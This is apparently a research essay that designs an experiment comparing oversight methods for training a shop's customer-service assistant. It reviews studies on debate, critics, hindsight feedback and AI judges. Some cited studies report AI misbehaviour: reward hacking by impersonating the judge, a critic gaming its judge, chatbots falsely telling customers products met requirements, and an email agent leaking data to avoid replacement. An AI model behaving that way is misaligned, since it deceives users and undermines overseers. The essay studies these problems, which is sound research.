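General warnings have worked poorly in past studies. In a follow-up study with 669 new writers, Röttger and colleagues warned some of them about typical distortions, such as AI making opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments, with 2,582 people in total, in which biased suggestions shifted writers' attitudes. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they warned people before and after and "nothing helped". A specific record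 of changes might work better than a warning, but that is untested.

Her explanations are also weak evidence. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people to choose the situations in which they would want an AI's help with writing. They ranked urgency as their most important reason, but it had no bearing on their choices. But participants in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) easily told very sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones when asked directly, so it is worth asking the owner specific questions about how the guide behaved as well as whether it influenced her.

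**A second judgement after a delay.** The owner judges some of the same replies again a few weeks later, without the guide. This catches mistakes made under pressure that wears off. For example, Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent messages written by the AI and regretted it at once, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". They also found users who had acted on false beliefs that the AI had endorsed. A delay would miss this kind of mistake, because most of those users still held the beliefs.

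People also change their answers from one week to the next for no particular reason, and an owner keeps learning from her shop, so the unguided group should repeat its judgements too. If guided owners reverse 20% of their verdicts and unguided owners reverse 18%, the guide probably added little short-lived pressure.

### Finding out when approval is mistaken

Michael thinks people are sometimes right when they say they were mistaken before, and that researchers have to find out when. The evidence supports the first claim. In Sabour and colleagues' study, 31.7% of purchase decisions improved after a talk with the neutral adviser, compared with about 5% after a talk with each manipulative one. To find out when people are right about this, researchers need a way to recognise a mistaken approval without already knowing what the owner really wants.

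Researchers could start by mixing factual questions with known answers into the reflection, such as whether late deliveries lose the shop customers, and recording when owners confidently adopt a wrong answer from the guide. This would show which topics and ways of advising are dangerous. Existing studies suggest that the circumstances matter. Sabour and colleagues found that harmful shifts were more common in purchasing decisions than in emotional ones, and Akbulut and colleagues found different effects in different subjects and countries. But an owner who resists false factual claims may still be easy to steer on a question of fairness.

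For questions of preference, a better test would vary the facts and the guide's aim separately. In a simulated shop, half the owners would see records in which angry customers get more refunds than patient ones, and the other half would see records in which both get the same. Within each half, some guides would quietly favour one refund rule for everybody and others case-by-case decisions.

Suppose 70% of owners who see the unequal records adopt the single rule, compared with 30% of those who see the equal records, so the facts make a difference of 40 points. If the guide's aim makes a difference of only 5 points, the owners' approval mostly reflects what they learned about the shop. If the aim also makes a difference of 40 points, similar owners are sincerely endorsing opposite rules because their guides had different aims, and their endorsement isn't reliable evidence of what they wanted.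 No published experiment seems to have made this comparison with a principal's own specification.

The result would still not reveal a bias that every guide shares, so the design still needs the group without AI. Researchers would also need to confirm any pattern on new owners. If approval proved reliable for rules about honesty but not for discounts, for example, they could keep only the verdicts on honesty.

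## Choosing the oversight methods to compare

In the judge-later version of the experiment, the shop owner reflects and then grades replies from several assistants. Researchers need at least three, all trained from the same model on the same complaints. An AI judge scores each assistant's replies against a specification, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The three assistants, or arms, differ in which specification the judge reads and what help the judge gets.

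| Arm | Specification in training | Help for the training judge |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | First | None |
| Method | First | An oversight method, such as a critic that argues against each reply |
| Ceiling | Refined | None |

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compared three similar arms on mathematics problems. In the floor arm, a weaker AI judge rewarded the model. The method arm added a critic. The ceiling arm, the only one to use the right answers in training, rewarded the model for matching them. In the shop, the refined specification takes the place of those answers.

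A method arm usually needs more computing than the floor, because the critic has to write objections and the judge has to read them. An extra arm can test whether the additional computing explains a gain. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on programming problems by giving the judge a second independent adviser instead of a critic. The judge still did worse than with debate.

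### What each arm may see

Neither the floor nor a method arm may use the refined specification or anything derived from it. Suppose a critic has read it and objects to a £45 refund because no person approved it. The assistant will soon learn the £40 threshold, even though it couldn't have inferred it from the first instruction. The owner will approve of the result, but only because the critic gave the assistant the answer. The arm has become a second ceiling, and its score doesn't measure how well the method would work for an owner who has not yet reflected.

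The surest protection is to finish training the floor and method arms before the owner starts to reflect, because the refined specification does not exist yet. Researchers store these assistants' replies to the test complaints and train only the ceiling arm afterwards. With published revisions, such as those of OpenAI's Model Spec, both texts already exist, so researchers have to control who and what can read the newer one.

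Some leaks are easy to overlook:

- Researchers pick a prompt, or the moment to stop training, by checking which version the owner prefers after reflection.
- Someone who helped the owner reflect also writes the critic's instructions.
- The owner answers the assistant's questions after she has started to change her mind.

Bowman and colleagues deliberately allowed a small leak by showing participants the correct answer after each question, so that they could learn which ways of using the AI worked. This seems to have done little harm, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work. But their questions covered many unrelated subjects. Refund cases share a few rules, so an assistant could learn from one revealed verdict how to handle dozens of others.

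If the owner judges debates during training, the arguments she hears from the models under test may change what she later wants. The training judge should therefore be an AI or another person, given only her first specification.

The shop's past complaints need a separate rule because they are not part of either specification. The owner learns from them that loud customers get more refunds, so if only the critic can read them, a gain might come from that access and not from the criticism. The floor's judge should be able to read them too.

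### Sandwiching on questions of fact

The main evidence about oversight methods comes from experiments with known answers. Bowman and colleagues tested the simplest method, letting people talk to an AI that often makes mistakes. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, one from specialist exams and one from QuALITY, a reading test with a five-minute limit and stories of about 5,000 words.

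On the exam questions, people scored 57% alone, the model scored 66% at best, and people with the model scored 75%. On the reading test, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%. People with the model therefore did better than either alone, but fell short of published estimates for experts, which are 90% on the exams and 93.5% on the reading test. People also accepted some false claims that sounded confident. Even when the participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time on the exams and 88% on the reading test.

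The samples were small, with four people per task and 100 questions in each condition. Bowman and colleagues had left out a fifth person on each task who, working alone, did better than the model. In the shop, that person would be like an owner whose first instruction already covers everything she later wants. Leaving out such owners makes an oversight method easier to test, but it also makes it harder to see how often owners don't need one.

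Debate adds an opponent who can expose false claims. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Consultancy represents a worst case of ordinary human feedback, where the person relies on an AI that may be misleading them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) made this comparison with human debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team. The judges could not read the story being debated and saw only arguments and short verified quotations. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters in a similar set-up. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to win debates.

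| Study | Debaters | Judges | Accuracy without an adviser | With consultancy | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Arnesen and colleagues | AI, trained to win | AI | – | 68% | 77% |

When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, they found no difference between debate and consultancy. But Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as AI debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

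Arnesen and colleagues also examined where the benefit came from. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants had no clear effect. But the judge reached 75% just by reading two one-sided cases together, each written without seeing the other. Most of the gain over a single consultant therefore came from having evidence for both sides, and rebuttal added little.

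All of these judges lacked a text that the debaters had read, so debate may have helped mainly by supplying quotations. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate still beat consultancy, but it had little or no advantage over letting a weaker judge answer alone.

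They also looked at cases where the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how people use AI. A lone adviser convinced the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When the adviser had an opponent, the judge caught far more of the wrong answers, though it also rejected a few more of the right ones.

### Debate in 2026

In his talk, Michael noted that these studies had made supervisors more accurate, while the real aim is to train more accurate models. The 2026 mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes closer to that aim. They used a weaker judge to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when training used the right answers. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with the right answers.

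The results from later in training probably matter more. Without a critic, the model learned to impress the judge instead of solving the problem. For example, by the time training was 30% complete, it was inserting comments impersonating the judge about 90% of the time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak.

The 45% figure compares the models at their peaks, which the researchers could find only because they had the right answers. In the shop, nobody may use the owner's later verdicts to decide when to stop training, so researchers should fix its length in advance. A critic might do even better when the length is fixed, since the floor model gets worse after its peak.

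The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In their post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe how it filled critiques with bold type and capital letters and insisted that the solution had a catastrophic flaw. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate and accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they may also have cut off useful explanations. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that a critic may lie during training because they discard it afterwards and keep only the model that writes the first answer.

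Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge, without training either. They tried five pairings of stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles. In three, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. The other two showed no benefit. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. They treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

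People may benefit from debate more consistently than weaker AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no improvement. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit for people carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this gain was not statistically significant.

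The advisers can also cooperate instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes advisers who work through their disagreement step by step until they reach a consensus. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average, but worsened two stronger judges' results by 3.7% and 2.8%. Researchers who plan to use a small, cheap judge should therefore consider this method too.

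A critic can thus make training on checkable questions more reliable, if it is better than the judge and can't win just by sounding confident. Neither Elasky and colleagues nor the 2026 mathematics study tested whether the benefit extends to tasks without a clear right answer. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones when the question is about values.

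### Why refunds are harder to debate

In a debate about a story, both sides know that a good quotation will help them win. In the shop, they may agree on every fact. A first-time customer bought a pan for thirty-eight pounds, the handle came loose, and the customer wrote a rude email. A critic could attack a full refund as too expensive or unfair to patient customers, and a refusal as unkind. As Michael pointed out, the objections worth making depend on the principal. A critic trained on many owners' verdicts would probably learn the arguments that move the average owner.

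In the mathematics experiment, one of the critic's tactics was to pick at ambiguities in the wording of a problem. This rarely won a majority of the judge's votes, because most of the problems had a clear meaning. The instruction "keep customers happy" is ambiguous in almost every difficult case, so the same tactic could work much more often.

Researchers can give the critic a short account of the owner's priorities, provided she writes it before reflecting. To test whether the account helps, they can train a second assistant with a critic that has a different owner's account. If the first owner approves of both assistants equally, the critic is not using the information specific to her.

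A critic could close part of the specification gap, for example by pointing out that the assistant promised a lid by Friday without checking stock. The idealization gap is harder to close, because if the critic objects that a polite customer with the same fault got nothing, a judge who strictly applies the first instruction can reply that the loud customer is now happy.

Researchers could instead tell the judge to predict what the owner would want after hearing both sides. This might bring the assistant closer to her later view, but nobody can check the predictions during training. Researchers should test the two instructions in separate arms, because the first tests whether criticism helps the judge apply her words and the second tests whether it helps the judge anticipate how she would change her mind.

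Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that future experiments on tasks without clear answers could use a more powerful AI as a stand-in for the truth. For refunds, such an AI, like an outside consultant, could not settle how much this owner should pay for goodwill.

### Training on the reasons behind an instruction

Other methods address the specification gap by trying to recover what the owner meant by an imperfect instruction. The simplest is to tell the assistant to follow her apparent purpose when it conflicts with her literal words. Specification Self-Correction, in which a model rewrites a flawed scoring rubric, could be another arm of the comparison.

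Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) address a related problem in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Developers usually train a model on a large body of text and then fine-tune it on examples of good behaviour. The same examples can fit many principles, so the model may learn the wrong one. Li and colleagues add a stage between these two steps, in which the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss the specification and the reasons for it.

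The demonstration used preferences about cheese. Two copies of a small Llama model were given different documents, one set explaining the preferences by a liking for affordable things and the other by pro-American values. Both copies then had the same fine-tuning on statements such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred more affordable options in subjects such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese fine-tuning.

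The owner's ratings are ambiguous in the same way. On the first day, she approves a full refund for a kettle that arrived with a cracked lid. Her reason might be that happy customers come back, or that the shop is responsible for what it sends. If a customer drops their kettle and complains loudly, the first reason may favour a refund, but the second does not.

Li and colleagues also tested the method on a more serious problem. A model working as a company's email agent discovered that it might be replaced and had a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. The table shows how often models took harmful actions.

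| Model | Before either kind of training | Fine-tuning on examples with written-out reasoning | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples for comparable results. This could matter a lot in the shop, where one owner may have time to rate only a few hundred replies. But the advantage may not last with more data. With enough examples of written-out reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, and both versions came so close to zero that the test could no longer distinguish them.

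It seems sensible to ask the owner to include her reasons, as well as her instruction, in her first specification. Li and colleagues took five rules and added either explanations or more detailed sub-rules of the same total length. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, but explanations worked better against one fault, in which a model reinterprets its rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this fault fell from 20% with the bare rules to 2% with explanations and 12% with sub-rules.

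For an arm of this kind, a model would write the documents from her first specification and those reasons. This could close much of the specification gap, because reasons cover cases she forgot to mention. It could narrow the idealization gap only if her early reasons already support conclusions that her early rules don't. For example, if she writes that she wants to be fair, the assistant might settle on equal refunds before she does. But if she writes that a happy customer is worth the price of a kettle, training may lead the assistant to apply that belief to pans and knives, and it could do worse than the floor. If she gives no reasons, the model writing the documents will supply its own, and the arm will test how well that model guesses.

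The documents might improve an assistant under any specification, so this arm also needs its own ceiling, trained on documents about the refined specification.

### Letting the assistant ask questions

The assistant can also ask the owner for missing information while it handles a complaint. The question tree described earlier is used to write a specification in advance, whereas these questions arise from actual cases. For example, if the assistant asked, "May I promise a lid by Friday without checking stock?", the owner would quickly say no, which would close part of the specification gap.

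Khan and colleagues found that letting judges question the debaters did not improve on ordinary debate, and Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect in a preliminary test. These results give little reason to expect much from questions, but the judges were questioning advisers whose goal was to win. The shop's assistant would be questioning the one person who knows, at least for now, what she wants.

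A question can also start to close the idealization gap. If the assistant asks whether an angry customer should get a refund that a polite one was denied, the owner may notice a problem with her policy. But because the assistant took part in her reflection, her later verdict is no longer independent of the assistant. To measure this influence, researchers can let the assistant question only half the owners and compare the two halves' refined rules.

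The owner should answer all questions before the reflection protocol begins, and researchers should save her answers. During the final test, the assistant may use those answers but may not ask her for new ones. If it asks a new question anyway, that question counts as its reply, and she can later judge whether it was right to ask. Researchers could limit the number of questions she answers to, say, five per hundred complaints. In a control arm, she could write the same number of extra notes without seeing any questions. This would show whether the assistant's choice of questions helped, or whether any extra information would have helped as much.

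A first study could compare only the floor, the ceiling and three other methods: an instruction to follow the owner's purpose, a single short critique, and a limited number of questions. Researchers should repeat the training several times for each method, because chance differences between runs can be as large as a method's effect. If the instruction does as well as the critique, there is little reason to use a critic.

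## Collecting the reference judgements

Michael wants the principal to look back and find the refined specification better than the first one. Researchers also need judgements of the assistants' replies. They can check whether a reply satisfies the refined rules, or ask the shop owner whether she approves of it now that she has reflected. The answers to these two questions will often agree, but researchers should record them separately.

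### The refined rules and the owner's own verdict

Suppose the refined rules send every refund above £40 to a person. A customer reports that a £45 glass jug shattered in her hand. The assistant tells her to stop using the other jug from the set and issues the refund itself. This breaks the rule, but the owner may be glad of it. The assistant could also follow every rule and still answer a grieving customer so briskly that the owner would be ashamed of the reply.

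| | Owner approves | Owner disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| Reply satisfies the rules | The assistant did what she wants | The rules leave something out, or she has changed her mind since writing them |
| Reply breaks the rules | A rule needs an exception, or she overlooked the breach | The assistant failed by both standards |

The owner's verdict should be the main reference, because the experiment tests whether the AI did what she wanted. The text is still useful because other people and AI judges can apply it to thousands of replies and use it to check whether an assistant trained on the refined rules follows them. For a published document such as OpenAI's Model Spec, the text is usually the only reference, since outsiders can't ask the company about each reply.

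Disagreements between the owner's verdicts and her refined rules also show how good the rules are. If she rejects one in ten replies that fully comply with the rules, an assistant that follows them perfectly will still disappoint her about that often. Researchers can show her the conflict and ask whether the rule or the verdict was mistaken. They should still keep her original verdict, because she may change it only because she was reminded of the rule.

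*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which a rule's wording conflicted with its purpose. A statement in the Model Spec told the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and admit its lack of expertise. AI judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR could prevent the harm. Ahmed and colleagues blame the statement's wording. The people who wrote the statement would probably have approved of those answers.

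Preparing the rules for a judge can create further conflicts. *BMMS* (2026), a study of whether models comply with written policies, reports that some rules lost their exceptions when researchers extracted them from a longer document. For example, a rule about handling instructions from other AI agents lost the clause that the agent need not follow them. Such losses make models look less compliant than they are, so the owner should be able to read any checklist made from her rules.

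### Judging before and after the outcome is known

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest controlled comparison of immediate and later judgement. In ordinary training on human feedback, people rate a conversation as soon as it ends, so they have to guess how useful the advice will be. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), they give feedback only after seeing a simulated outcome.

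Liang and colleagues define two values for a conversation:

Foresight value = E[U(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from the person's own beliefs, b(s | z)

Hindsight value = E[U(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from a separate model of the world, P(s)

Here, s is the state of the world, z is the person's state of mind after the conversation, θ is their preferences, and U is the benefit they can expect from what they do next. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making a customer too optimistic, because the conversation shapes z, which shapes the customer's beliefs. It can't raise the hindsight value this way if the model that simulates the outcome doesn't receive the conversation as input.

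They also prove that seeing more of the outcome helps. If the evaluator sees N steps of what follows, the estimated difference in value between two AI policies is wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, says how much less each later step counts, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. The limit shrinks quickly as N grows. In the shop, a week of outcomes might show the owner which lids never arrived, but not which customers stopped buying from her.

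The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In each setting, a customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chose one of three options or none. The chatbot could see every feature of the options, but the customer had to ask about them. Choosing nothing scored 0, and choosing an option that lacked the required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, if two televisions had 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one would score 0.77.

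The chatbots were small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the feedback. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons between two conversations for training and 1,000 for validation in each setting, and tested the chatbots on another 1,200 scenarios.

In all three settings, training a chatbot on immediate feedback raised customers' satisfaction but lowered their utility, meaning their actual benefit. In one shopping run with Llama-2-7B, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but average utility was −0.71. This chatbot had learned to claim that televisions met the 8K requirement when they did not. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18. Hindsight feedback still helped when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, with a utility of 0.12.

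Liang and colleagues then tested two finished shopping chatbots on 200 people, divided among ten scenarios. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 straight after deciding. Buyers then learned whether their item met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. Those choices gave the regret rate.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Utility | Regret rate |
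|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so they did not reveal that one chatbot was misleading its customers. This is good evidence that advice is better judged after its consequences are known, at least where they are easy to describe.

The study is weaker evidence about specification sandwiching, because the evaluators learned facts but kept their values. The same θ appears in both formulas, and the researchers gave participants their requirements, so nobody could later decide that 8K resolution wasn't worth the money. This is similar to the position of an owner who finds out that the promised lids never arrived, but not to that of an owner who starts to care about treating customers equally.

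Liang and colleagues also simulated most of the feedback. To check the simulation, they had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The AI's preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. But a majority of 30 hides individual differences, and people had little to disagree about because the requirement was stated.

People can miss a failure even when they judge after seeing the outcome. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 model. The customer bought it, found that it had the right racks and saw no reason to complain. Similarly, an owner who reads only about customers who wrote in will learn nothing about those who gave up. She needs to see what happened to both groups before she judges.

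### Ratings two days later

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared immediate and delayed ratings in everyday use. For two weeks, a browser extension asked eight people to rate conversations with chatbots on topics such as homework, shopping and travel. When a related email later appeared in their Gmail account, the extension showed them the conversation again and asked for new ratings.

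The extension captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice, 44 hours apart on average. They changed their relevance rating 54 times, lowering it in 36 cases, and their trust rating 40 times, lowering it in 32. They changed their clarity rating 29 times, always downwards. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it could still be due to chance, since five qualities were tested with eight participants.

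The interviews are more useful, because they show why people revise a judgement. One participant relied on ChatGPT and confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another followed a recipe and found that it was confusing and made too little food. Some revisions were upward. One participant consulted several papers after a conversation about a school project, then raised the ratings for relevance and accuracy.

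Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight bias may explain some revisions, and that people may judge more critically when they know they are being studied. The researchers had no objective measure of whether the later ratings were better. The study also can't show how many ratings would have changed if participants had learned nothing new, a question that matters just as much for the shop owner.

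### How much a judgement moves by itself

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured this with 63 researchers at Duke University. Each rated six AI-generated research ideas and one written by people, then did the same again, typically about three weeks later. The human-written idea was the same both times, though nobody had told the participants it would return.

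The two ratings of the repeated idea agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect. An individual's score would have had to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 for the researchers to be confident that the person's view had changed. But the importance that participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly, so people's priorities may be more stable than their judgements of individual cases.

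Between the two rounds, the researchers had fitted an AI evaluator to the first ratings and used it to pick better ideas. The new AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher, but the unchanged human idea gained 0.44 points, and no improvement remained once the researchers allowed for that. Both shifts were small compared with the noise, so the evaluator may still have helped a little. Without the repeated human idea, the researchers could easily have reported a gain they had no good evidence for.

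The same mistake could happen in the shop experiment. Researchers can train the ceiling assistant only after the owner has reflected, so its replies arrive last. If she judged the other assistants' replies first and the ceiling assistant's a month later, a change in her mood could look like an effect of the refined rules. She should judge all the assistants' replies in the same sessions.

### A procedure for the owner's verdicts

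A study with five assistants and 40 test complaints produces 200 replies. If the owner judges every reply once and 30 of them a second time, at a minute per judgement, she needs almost four hours, so several short sessions are better than one long one. The five replies to a complaint should appear in different sessions, so that she judges each on its merits instead of looking for the best.

**Before reflection.** The floor and method assistants have already finished training, so the owner can judge a random third of their replies by what she wants that day. She judges these again at the end, along with the replies she has not seen. If her final verdicts on the two groups differ noticeably, the early look may have influenced her. Replies she first rejects and later approves will be among the most interesting. For example, she might think a refusal to refund a loud customer is stingy at first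 and fair a month later.

After reflection, she sees the complaint, the reply and the facts that the assistant had, and judges the reply based on the shop as it was on the first day. She should not see her written rules while she does this, or she may check the reply against them instead of saying what she thinks. Other people can do that check.

She should also give her verdict before she learns how that complaint ended. She needs to know what generous refunds usually lead to, but an assistant that reasonably trusted a customer who turned out to be lying did nothing wrong. If researchers want to know how much individual outcomes affect her verdict, they can then reveal the ending and ask again.

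**Hiding the source.** Researchers remove the assistants' names and shuffle the replies. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) did the same with advice written by people and by AI. Style can still reveal which assistant wrote a reply, for instance if one always writes in bullet points. Putting every reply in the same plain format helps, but rewording the replies would change what the owner is judging. Afterwards, researchers can ask her to guess which replies came from the assistant trained on her refined rules. She may guess well because those replies follow the rules better, so this test should use only replies that follow them equally well.

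**Old cases and repeats.** Each session mixes new complaints with a few that she discussed during reflection. The old ones show whether her standards have changed, but they should not count towards the main score, because she wrote her rules with them in mind. The 30 repeated replies show how often she contradicts herself. She should see some again within a few days, which mostly reveals carelessness, and others after several weeks, which also reveals changes in her standards. Zhang, Wang and Chen repeated only one idea per person and recommend using more.

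A "cannot say" option lets the owner report having no clear view, which a forced choice between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" would hide. If someone finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable but has to pick one, the answer looks the same as a firm opinion. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove that nobody can reliably recover the lost information from forced answers, even if people never make mistakes, and they suggest adding a "maybe" option. In their simulations, one rating per item with that option was as useful for choosing an AI judge as three ratings without it.

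The owner needs two such options, because "either reply would be fine" is different from "I don't know enough to decide". She may give the first answer about a £5 discount for a late parcel, meaning she is happy for the assistant to choose. The second answer means she needs more information. If researchers can supply it without revealing who wrote the reply, she can judge the case again. If she still gives that answer for many complaints, she probably needed more time to reflect on the topic.

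### Using AI judges for the rest

One owner can judge a few hundred replies, but an experiment may produce many thousands. An AI judge can extend either reference to the remaining replies. It uses the refined rules to estimate whether a reply complies with them. If it also has a sample of the owner's verdicts and reasons, it can try to predict whether she would approve.

Predicting one person's preferences is harder than predicting a majority's. In an experiment in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a language model was given some of a buyer's choices between two descriptions and had to predict the rest. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper concludes that this is too low to replace people. Liang and colleagues' perfect match came from predicting what most of 30 people preferred, so it is weak evidence about whether an AI can stand in for one shop owner.

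Checking compliance with a text is easier, but the result depends on the judge. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether models follow their developers' published rules. They divided documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements and used GPT-4.1 to help generate 20 test prompts for each. They had 16 models from six developers answer the prompts, and AI judges marked each answer as compliant or not.

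For their main measure, one model from each company answered the prompts and then judged its own answers against that company's document. Anthropic's model complied in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9% and Google's in 64%. The documents differ, so these figures can't be used to rank how well the companies' models behave. The scores changed little when the researchers averaged the verdicts of judges from all three companies, which suggests that the models did not greatly favour their own answers. But a model can misread the rules in the same way when answering and when judging, and judges from different companies can share a misreading, as the CPR answers show. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the tests OpenAI has since released of how well models follow its Model Spec.

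Judges also differ in how strict they are. In the stress test of the Model Spec by Zhang and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1% of the answers and OpenAI's o3 with 35.5% of the same answers. Most of the conflicts they checked came from different readings of the text rather than carelessness. In *BMMS*, GPT-4o was found to break strict rules in 22.5%, 35% or 42.5% of 40 tests, depending on the judge. Even one judge can be inconsistent. When judges in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) scored the same response ten times, at least one score in five differed from the judge's most common score.

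Researchers therefore have to test any AI judge against the owner's verdicts before they rely on it. The following steps would do this:

1. Divide her verdicts by complaint, and use some complaints to instruct the judge and the others to test it. Otherwise the judge may already have seen her opinion of another reply to the same complaint.
2. Let the judge answer "either is fine" and "not enough information" too. In a case study by Guerdan and colleagues, in which five models rated toxic comments, the usual way of choosing a judge picked one that performed 34% worse than the best choice.
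3. Compare the judge's agreement with her to her agreement with herself on the repeated replies. If she repeats her own verdict 85% of the time, nobody should expect a judge to match her 95% of the time.
4. Report agreement separately for the changed cases, since they may be too few to affect the overall figure much.
5. Report it separately for each assistant as well. A judge that reads the refined rules may be too generous to the ceiling assistant, which learned to please an AI judge reading the same rules.

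The final judge should also come from a different model family than the judge used in training, because the assistant may have learned the training judge's weaknesses. If every judge fails on the changed cases, researchers can show the owner the replies on which several judges disagree, again with a random sample of the rest.

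## Computing the score and reading it

Once the shop owner has judged the replies, each assistant has an approval rate, the share of its replies that she approves of. A rate of 80% is hard to interpret alone. It would be impressive if the floor assistant, trained on the first specification, reached 50%, and unimpressive if it reached 79%. Researchers can therefore compare the method's rate with the floor and with the ceiling assistant, trained on the refined specification:

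Gap recovered = (method − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A method scores 0 if it does only as well as plain training on the first specification, and 1 (100%) if it does as well as training on the refined specification.

The measure comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study of whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. They trained large models on labels from a small one. The floor was the small model's own performance, and the ceiling was the large model's performance when trained on correct labels. With a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when an extra training term encouraged it to be confident in its own predictions. The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to predicting what the owner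 will approve.

These percentages can't be compared with a score from the shop, because the floors differ. GPT-4 recovered half the gap just by training on the weak labels. The equivalent assistant in the shop, which trains on the first specification without further help, scores 0 by definition, so the floor already includes anything an assistant works out for itself from the owner's first instruction.

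### A worked example

In an invented example, researchers test three assistants on 400 complaints, 100 of which are changed cases. The owner judges a few hundred of the 1,200 replies. The researchers test an AI judge against her verdicts, then use it to predict the rest.

| Assistant | Approved, unchanged cases (300) | Approved, changed cases (100) | Approved, all cases (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 270 | 10 | 280 (70%) |
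| Method | 267 | 55 | 322 (80.5%) |
| Ceiling | 276 | 88 | 364 (91%) |

Over all cases, the gap recovered is

(80.5 − 70) / (91 − 70) = 10.5 / 21 = 50%

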